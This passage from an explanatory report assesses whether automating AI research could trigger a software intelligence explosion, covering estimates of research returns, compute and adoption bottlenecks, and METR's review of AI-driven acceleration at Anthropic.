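By these estimates, AI software has had much higher returns than the economy as a whole and much lower returns than chips. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for chips and 0.32 for the American economy. Corn yields roughly doubled while research effort doubled more than four times, so r for corn was below a quarter.

The estimate for the whole economy is uncertain. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the same data and got a similar r of about 0.25, but they could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose together so closely that 66 annual observations were only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes more researchers raised American productivity must have reasons other than these data.

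For chess, the estimated effect of testing on progress was statistically significant. But developers may have run more tests when they had promising ideas, which the analysis does not correct for. The other software fields have only one average growth rate each, which is too little data to test whether the equation fits.

### How fast AI software has become more efficient

Estimates of AI's efficiency growth differ by more than a factor of ten. The table shows the r each estimate would imply if research effort grew at Tadepalli's rate of 0.86 a year.

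| What the estimate measures | Gain in efficiency per year | Growth rate | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |
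| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives half the weight to the cost of running models, because this determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its computers. Each of the other three measures gets a sixth. The cost measure also has the shortest record, based on the prices of a few freely downloadable models between April 2024 and November 2025.

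The low estimate in the last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the savings to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 that applies at any scale.

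An innovation can save little computing in a small model but a great deal in a large one. Part of the measured gain in efficiency may therefore come from companies training larger models. That part would stop growing in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because the amount of computing power would be fixed.

An r of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic, though. Companies would still have their existing computers, so they could still use a new algorithm that helps only in very large models. Finding such algorithms is the harder problem. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) describes University of Chicago research which found that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and test. A company with a million AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but too few computers to find out which ones work.

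Some estimates are much higher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also counts improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompting and access to tools. It cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these give a threefold gain each year, on top of a threefold gain in training. A ninefold gain a year would imply an r of about 2.6. But many of these techniques use more computing each time the model runs, so they make a model more capable without necessarily letting a company run more AI researchers on the same computers.

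The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score. These figures are weak evidence about r, because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper, when companies change their pricing, or when they spend more on training a small model to match a larger one.

### What counts as research effort

The measure of effort can matter just as much. Ho and Whitfill got an r of 1.89 for language models by counting papers, but they also describe a measure that combines OpenAI's staff with its spending on computing. They estimate that staff grew at a rate of 0.85 and computing at 1.3, and they give computing about two-thirds of the weight because it takes about two-thirds of the research budget. Effort then grows at about 1.15 a year. With their estimate of 1.1 for efficiency growth, r is about 0.96.

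Both measures leave out ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to work in computer vision. OpenAI also draws on research from universities, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. Including universities would make measured effort grow more slowly, which would raise the estimate of r.

Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 percent a year. If effort is measured by that growth, r would be about 4.4 instead of 1.07. But many of those people do work that has little to do with making leading AI models more efficient, so the right figure is probably between the two.

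Headcounts also include lawyers and sales staff, who may have increased faster than researchers. They leave out the work that AI already does in research, which Tadepalli assumes was small over the period. Half the weight in his efficiency figure goes to estimates that mostly cover the decade before ChatGPT, but he divides that figure by staff growth since late 2022. If effort grew more slowly in that decade, this mismatch makes his estimate of r too low.

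Computing power is the most serious omission, because researchers use it to run experiments. It grew rapidly at laboratories over these years, and some of the efficiency gains probably came from running more and larger experiments. Dividing by staff growth alone means attributing all of those gains to people.

If computing contributes two-thirds of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's second measure, only the other third can grow in a software intelligence explosion. They calculate that this would reduce their estimates of r by two-thirds, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, and put all of them below 1. How far extra researchers can make up for limited computing is therefore as important as r.

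### More AI researchers or more capable ones

Another weakness of the idea production function is that it represents all research effort by a single number, so enough poor researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, a vast number of copies of a weak AI might never achieve what one strong AI could.

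His model therefore divides research into many tasks and lets AI improve in efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit total research. In Tadepalli's baseline, where tasks can partly substitute for one another, an unlimited supply of AI workers would raise total research at most about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it can do 90 percent.

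If AI improves only in capability, there are too few AI workers. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and its computers can run enough AI to do the work of 1,000 more. However many tasks AI learns to do, the company cannot get more than 2,000 researchers' worth of work, because the same computers have to handle all of those tasks.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability. The return on efficiency is the r of 1.07. The return on capability is how many times the ceiling on total research doubles each time research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

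### Estimating capability from time horizons

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli converts this into a return on capability in four steps:

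1. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
2. He estimates how working hours divide between short and long tasks, using the times people took on METR's own tasks. On his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.
3. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but he counts only 46 percent of this growth, because the rest came from using more computing to train models.
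4. He divides the resulting rate of automation by the growth rate of research effort, and adjusts for how well tasks can make up for one another.

The result is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Capability therefore seems to be improving more than fast enough, while efficiency is borderline.

However, the second step rests on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of which took longer than 18.5 hours. METR also chose its tasks to test AI, and they have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they may be a poor guide to laboratory work. Tadepalli's estimate of the return on capability would be about 1.4 if he had included tasks longer than one hour, or if he had assumed that tasks could not make up for one another at all. With both changes, it would be about 0.5, and progress would slow down.

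### Why 49 percent is not a probability

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. In 49 percent of them, the returns for capability and efficiency were both above 1, the model's condition for a software intelligence explosion. Only the return for capability was above 1 in another 37 percent, only the return for efficiency in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent.

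The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. He considers the data too noisy for a precise probability even if the model is right. The result is close to half largely because the estimated return on efficiency is close to 1. Without Gundlach and colleagues' low estimate, that return would rise from 1.07 to about 1.26, and would exceed 1 in roughly 70 percent of simulations instead of 56 percent.

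His finding that efficiency is usually the tighter constraint is more reliable. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. Mistakes in measuring research effort can't change which return is lower, because he divides both by the same growth rate. But the finding depends on METR's tasks, and capability could be the tighter constraint if real research contains much more long or poorly defined work than those tasks do.

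The growth rate of efficiency also affects the outcome more than any other input does. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 percent.

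### Extrapolating from research led by people

Even a precise estimate of r for the past might not apply once AI does the research. Economists developed the idea production function for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research effort could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and Ho and Whitfill would not be surprised if the function described such rapid growth badly.

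For example, the equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. With enough of them, it predicts almost unlimited progress within minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come before others. These limits affect how fast an acceleration could go more than whether it would start.

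The equation could also be too pessimistic. Past estimates of r measure the effect of adding human researchers, but AI researchers could also become more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill say there is very little data on whether a researcher who is twice as intelligent is worth two ordinary ones or many more. Tadepalli's model also leaves out much of this effect. If an AI chose research directions better than the best people do, that would appear in the model only as doing the same task more efficiently.

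Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of existing data would add little, and that experiments would be more useful. Laboratories could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. They could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. But testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much computing as training a leading AI model, which very few organisations can afford.

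## What could hold growth back after research is automated

An r above 1 is enough for accelerating progress only if AI researchers can replace everything else research needs. Human judgement, computing power for experiments and time to run them may stay scarce even when AI researchers are plentiful. Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

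### The tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of work, and AI learns to do 90 of them instantly and for free. People still have to do the other 10 hours, so a team can finish at most ten projects in the time one used to take. Making the AI better at the work it already does wouldn't raise that limit. Economists call tasks complements when a shortage of one limits the value of the others.

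Teams often have some choice about how much of each task they use. For example, they might run more simulations so that they need fewer human judgements. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can make up for another. At σ = 0, every project needs fixed amounts of every task. As long as σ is below 1, even unlimited AI labour raises research only to a ceiling. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli gives a formula for this ceiling, as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone:

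ceiling = (1 − share)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here "share" is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 22 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 460 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

When AI does 90 percent of the tasks, human researchers can all move to the remaining 10 percent and get ten times as much of that work done. At σ = 0, total research output also rises tenfold. At σ = 0.5, the huge supply of AI work partly makes up for the shortage of human work, which raises output by another factor of ten. If the researchers lack the skills to move, the gain from moving disappears, so at σ = 0 automation adds nothing.

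Automating more tasks or hiring more people for the remaining ones raises the ceiling, but getting close to it takes a great deal of AI labour. With σ at 0.5 and 90 percent of tasks automated, AI labour equal to 100 times the human workforce gives 55 times as much research, and 1,000 times the workforce gives 93 times as much. Progress speeds up by less than this if researchers duplicate each other's work.

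The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI. His range of 0 to 0.83 puts the ceiling for 90 percent automation between 10 and about 760,000. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 study of AI coding tools, estimates an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review. If that held for all research tasks, the ceiling would be about 22. But review is only one step in research, and AI might take over reviewing too.

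### Weak links in past automation

Economists use the same idea to explain why earlier automation didn't make growth explode. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti divide production in key sectors of the US economy into tasks and estimate how fast machines and people have improved at them. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Over 30 years, this gap makes machines about 2.4 times as productive relative to people as they were at the start. The main benefit of automating a task is therefore that productivity at that task then grows at the faster rate of machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for around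 half of past growth. These numbers are preliminary, and an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave the gap as at least 5 points.

American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, despite a great deal of automation. Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. He writes in the 2026 working-paper version that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

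The share of income that goes to computers fits this explanation. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* reports that it rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes very cheap receives a smaller share of spending. Nordhaus's simulation of a singularity required an elasticity above 1. The falling share is decent evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, which mostly did narrow tasks, but weaker evidence about AI that could also do the tasks around them.

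Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation gradually spreads through the production of both goods and ideas. In the path that *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) describes, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, which amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of extra annual growth over 14 years. In that path, a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

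In their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth instead rises to 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger still finds this too slow and expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

The large gap between these scenarios suggests that the pace of automation matters at least as much to the forecast as weak links do. History may be a poor guide to that pace. Engineers built tractors and welding robots for particular tasks, so automation spread one task at a time, but a general-purpose AI could learn many tasks at once.

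### How fast automation has to spread

Davidson and colleagues do not expect bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth, because they expect automation to be fast. The ceiling that bottlenecks impose rises whenever the share of automated tasks does.

Tadepalli's model, which treats the speed of automation in a similar way, shows how fast is fast enough. Suppose that each 1 percent improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. The ceiling on research then rises by μ/(1−σ) percent. For progress to keep accelerating, this has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

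λμ/(1−σ) > β

AI efficiency also has to improve fast enough.

If λ and β both equal 1, each doubling of AI technology has to cut the share of tasks left to humans by more than half at σ = 0, by more than 29 percent at σ = 0.5, and by more than 24 percent at σ = 0.61. If AI already does 90 percent of tasks and σ is 0.5, ten doublings would have to reduce the human share from 10 percent to less than about 0.3 percent.

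Full automation is therefore not necessary by any particular date, which is a good answer to the claim that a single task that can't yet be automated must halt progress. But the condition requires the human share to keep shrinking at the same proportional rate, even when only the tasks hardest to automate are left. Some may be hard for machines, and others may stay with people because companies or governments insist on human approval. If automation stopped at 99 percent, research could still rise a hundredfold or more, but progress would eventually slow again.

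### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

AI that did every research task would still need computers to test its ideas. Tadepalli leaves this need out of his model, which uses computing power only to run the AI researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how much this matters. In their model, σ measures how easily research labour can replace computing power for experiments. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of computers stays fixed. In the notation of the idea production function, software progress then explodes under these conditions:

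| Elasticity between labour and computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ = 1 | r above 1 divided by labour's weight in research |
| σ below 1 | β below 0, so that each discovery makes the next one easier |

If labour has a weight of one-third, the condition in the middle row holds only if r is above 3, which is higher than the central estimates for language models and computer vision. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

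To estimate σ, they used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee, as expected if computing and researchers are good substitutes. The estimate is 2.58, meaning that each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58 percent rise in computing per employee. On this evidence, more research labor can largely replace computing.

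But experiments have also become bigger. A laboratory that wants to improve its largest models may need to test ideas on models of nearly that size, which takes far more computing than it used to. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on how many such experiments a laboratory can afford. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

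Neither result is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. If the first estimate described research correctly, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed it.

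In practice, the bottleneck depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same computers can run a thousand times as many useful tests. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions in the table, but AI that kept getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests could escape the bottleneck, at least for a time.

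*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to respond to the worry that limited computing power could hold back progress. It describes a laboratory with as much computing power as today's leading laboratories but far fewer researchers and much less time. The post argues that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should expect many fast AI researchers to make correspondingly more.

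The inference is weaker than it looks, because when labour and computing are complements, a laboratory can suffer badly from losing researchers and still gain little from having more. If the two have equal weight and σ is 0.5, cutting the number of researchers to a tenth cuts research effort by a factor of 5.5, but having ten times as many raises it by a factor of only 1.8.

### Work that has to happen in order

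Even with plenty of computers, some research can't happen all at once, as Ho and Whitfill pointed out. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), Phil Trammell of Epoch AI gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

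Trammell argues that today's tools limit how many researchers can be useful at once, and that the idea production function leaves this limit out. Better tools raise the limit. For instance, an accurate simulator of a factory would let engineers test many changes in parallel. He calls such tools parallelization technology and counts Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example.

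The effect on growth depends on how quickly this limit rises. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2, and each doubling of AI software also doubles the number of AI researchers. If the number who can usefully work together doubles too, progress speeds up by 41 percent with each doubling of software, as in the usual model. If that number rises by 68 percent, progress speeds up by only 19 percent. If it rises by 41 percent, progress does not speed up, and growth is only exponential even though r is 2.

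AI research has two bottlenecks of this kind. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra computers allow more runs but don't finish each run sooner. Researchers also have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and records without years of education. He thinks this could bring a large but limited one-time jump in useful research.

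Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he argues that an r above 1 isn't enough by itself to establish this or to show when it would happen. This criticism of the standard models is convincing, but nobody knows yet how tight the limit is. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

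The time between one AI system and the next also limits the speed of growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a loop in which an improvement speeds up research only after it has gone into a successor system. The model uses the ratio of the extra research productivity from an improvement to the growing difficulty of further progress. If this ratio is 1.5, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 per development cycle. With six-month cycles, the effect would take at least ten months to double, however many researchers there were. Shorter cycles would raise this limit, so it slows an explosion but does not rule one out.

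### Energy, factories and physical limits

The skeptics who see intelligence as only one of many limits on growth describe the economy as a network of interdependent tools. Even a pencil takes materials and machines from so many industries that nobody knows how to make one from scratch, and a computer chip takes far more. If AI greatly improved chip designs, manufacturers would still need better machines, or more of them, to make the chips.

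Some skeptics point to energy as a constraint. World energy use has grown roughly in step with the economy, and its growth has been slowing as well. If that link held, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would have to double its energy supply every 2.6 years. The skeptics doubt that better software would lead to such an expansion.

They also argue that many important technologies are close to their physical limits. Electric motors, pumps and power lines work at around 90 percent efficiency, so no invention can make them twice as efficient. Transistors can't shrink much further. By the early 2020s, the fastest supercomputer was about a tenth as fast as it would have been if the trend from 1993 to 2013 had continued.

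The examples are selective, though. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, an ideal heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while actual ones deliver about four. A typical field turns about 0.1 percent of its sunlight into food, and crushing rock is about 1 percent efficient. Ordinary computing might become about 100,000 times more efficient before reaching its physical limits.

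An economy can also grow by building more machines of the same quality. According to an Epoch AI analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the computation used to train notable AI models has doubled roughly every six months. That is much faster than chips have improved, and companies achieved it largely by using more chips for longer. If AI and robots could also build power stations and chip factories, a shortage of construction workers and engineers would no longer slow the expansion. Erdil and Besiroglu's model of cheap AI workers depends on this kind of growth.

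The record of AI companies only partly supports the idea that the whole economy could expand rapidly. A small industry can grow quickly by drawing chips, electricity and money away from other uses, which the whole economy can't do. For world output to grow explosively, mines, power stations and factories would all have to expand at the same time, and the slowest of them would limit overall growth.

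Physical limits matter more to how long fast growth could last than to whether it could begin. The same skeptics cite estimates that computing would reach its ultimate limits in less than 250 years if it kept growing at its current rate. But even at 3 percent a year, an economy would grow 1,600-fold in 250 years, and at 30 percent a year it would grow that much in 28 years. The time it takes to build physical equipment is a better reason than the laws of physics to doubt explosive growth in the near future.

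### Slow adoption

People and institutions can hold growth back even where the technology is ready. The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI's abilities, but *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) argues that much of the economy will be slow to use them. He expects universities, government agencies and heavily subsidised industries to adopt AI late or badly. As other goods get cheaper, these slow sectors will take up a larger share of spending, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

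In his example, AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, but American regulators approve drugs no faster than before, so approval limits the supply of new medicines. He makes a similar argument about teams of people and AI. In some kinds of work, the weakest member determines how well the whole team does, as in basketball, where opponents can keep attacking the worst defender. Once AI is good enough, the weakest member of such a team will be human, and further improvements in AI will add little.

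Some human jobs may also survive because customers want a person to do them. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that machines can already pour coffee, but baristas in Washington earned more than $17 an hour in 2023. Richer customers can afford human service, so an economy may never automate everything it could.

Electricity took up to forty years to spread, and Cowen expects AI to spread faster than that, but more slowly than its developers think. He guesses it will raise annual growth by half a percentage point. If growth would otherwise have been 2 percent, incomes after 30 years would be about 16 percent higher than without AI.

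Cowen's examples are persuasive for the next decade or so, especially in medicine and government, but less so as permanent limits. A company that mixes people and AI may waste much of what the AI could do, but a new company run almost entirely by AI would avoid this, and competition could force others to follow. Cowen also presents his figure as a guess. He notes that American growth has rarely been far from 2 percent and that he can't fully explain why, which makes it hard to know what could change it.

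### Fast software in a slower economy

Most of these limits apply much more to the economy than to AI software. An AI company can run better software on its existing computers without waiting for a drug regulator or a new power station, and it can adopt its own inventions immediately. Its main constraints are computing power for experiments, steps that must be done one after another, and research tasks that AI can't yet do. Burtsev similarly separates limits on deployment from the loop in which AI improves AI, so a shortage of physical infrastructure could restrict how widely people use AI without stopping it from improving.

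An explosion in software might therefore raise output surprisingly little at first. If software accounts for 2 percent of an economy's income and σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent, because every other input would stay the same.

The effect is much larger if software also takes over work that people do now. If AI could do half of all tasks in the economy without limit, and people moved to the other half, the ceiling formula gives a fourfold increase in output at σ = 0.5. Even if this happened within ten years, growth would average about 15 percent a year, half the threshold for explosive growth. For growth to be faster or last longer, AI would have to take over more tasks, including physical ones, or lead to enough new technology to make the remaining tasks more productive.

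Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* predicts that most of the economic gains will come from AI doing ordinary work across the economy. Software research could still determine how soon AI can do that work.

A software takeoff could be dangerous even if economic growth stayed slow. Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers forward. Strengthening a chain requires improving nearly every link, but breaking one link is enough to do serious damage. Someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had transformed the rest of the economy.

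## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI companies already use their own models to write code and run experiments. Whether this leads to a takeoff depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Economists published a rough estimate of this in September 2026, and in November outside researchers reported what they found inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

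### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues, who are nine economists, divide the feedback loop into three links. More research makes AI software more efficient, greater efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity rises when the other rises by 1 percent. AI progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computers if the three multiply to more than 1:

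return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research, r, is set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Doubling the computing used in training raises the score by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to 6.5 in their formula (4.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.

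They had almost no evidence for the remaining link, so they calculated how strong it would have to be. If x is the increase in research effort from one point on the index, then

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.154

Each point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 percent, continuously compounded, which is a total increase of nearly 17 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research that much more productive. At exactly this rate, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, which is the break-even point when r is 1.

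To estimate the actual gain, they start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with a coding agent, a program that can write and run code with little supervision. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came over those 16 points, the gain per point is

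ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 percent. The three links then multiply to 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Product of the three links |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2 percent | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 4 percent | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 9 percent | 0.56 |
| 11.7-fold | 15 percent | 1 |

### How far to trust the 9 percent

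The link from capability to research effort is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. The figure also covers only how much faster people do their own work, while research also needs computing for experiments. If labour has a weight of one-third, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and the gain per point drops to 3 percent.

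But 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If AI added nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent gain would be 17 percent per point, above the threshold. The economists think the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could now be stronger than their average implies.

Their paper also describes a way to estimate this link without surveys. Existing studies imply that one point on the index is equivalent to running 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending used to run AI gives the increase in research effort. For that increase to reach 15 percent, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI workers under the high estimate, or all of it under the low one. No company has published its share of spending. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research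 computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1 percent or less.

The threshold also depends on how fast software efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for all stages of AI development. If research effort still tripled each year, the low estimate would raise the threshold to 42 percent and the high one would lower it to 7 percent, in which case a gain of 9 percent would be enough. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine, call the calibration "very loose" and meant as a first draft, so it is more useful for showing what to measure than for ruling out an acceleration.

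### What companies report about themselves

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code has become the bottleneck, because people can't review it as fast as Claude writes it.

Anthropic also says that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, though people still supervised the work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models to rate the tasks.

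In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued that the level of automation had risen but had not kept accelerating. This is weak evidence against a runaway loop, because the automated share can't exceed 100 percent and must eventually rise more slowly even if research keeps speeding up.

The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Under the ceiling formula for automated research, even unlimited AI labour on 26 percent of tasks would make research only 1.4 times as fast if doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another (σ = 0), and 1.8 times as fast if it partly can (σ = 0.5). The total effect could be larger because AI also helps people with tasks it doesn't lead.

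Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. For example, if coding and other work have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, eight times as much code raises research output 2.8-fold. The inference assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

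Anthropic has also published a more direct test of research judgement, comparing Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. These results matter more than the amount of code, because many people expect judgement to limit automated research.

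Measurements outside the companies give smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In controlled trials, METR (2026) found that early-2025 AI made experienced open-source developers take 19 percent longer on their tasks. In a later trial, some of the same developers seemed to finish 18 percent sooner with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 percent sooner to 9 percent later. The developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI tended to drop out of the later trial, so it probably understates the speed-up. The Decoder reports that METR would like to compare the same AI researchers working with and without AI, but that this is hard to organise.

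### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

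In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict this, because if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, which is less than double. Still, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

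This is the best available evidence that the feedback has begun, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The tests mostly have clear answers, so they are weaker evidence about work whose goal is also unclear.

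Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's own researchers disagreed on some points.

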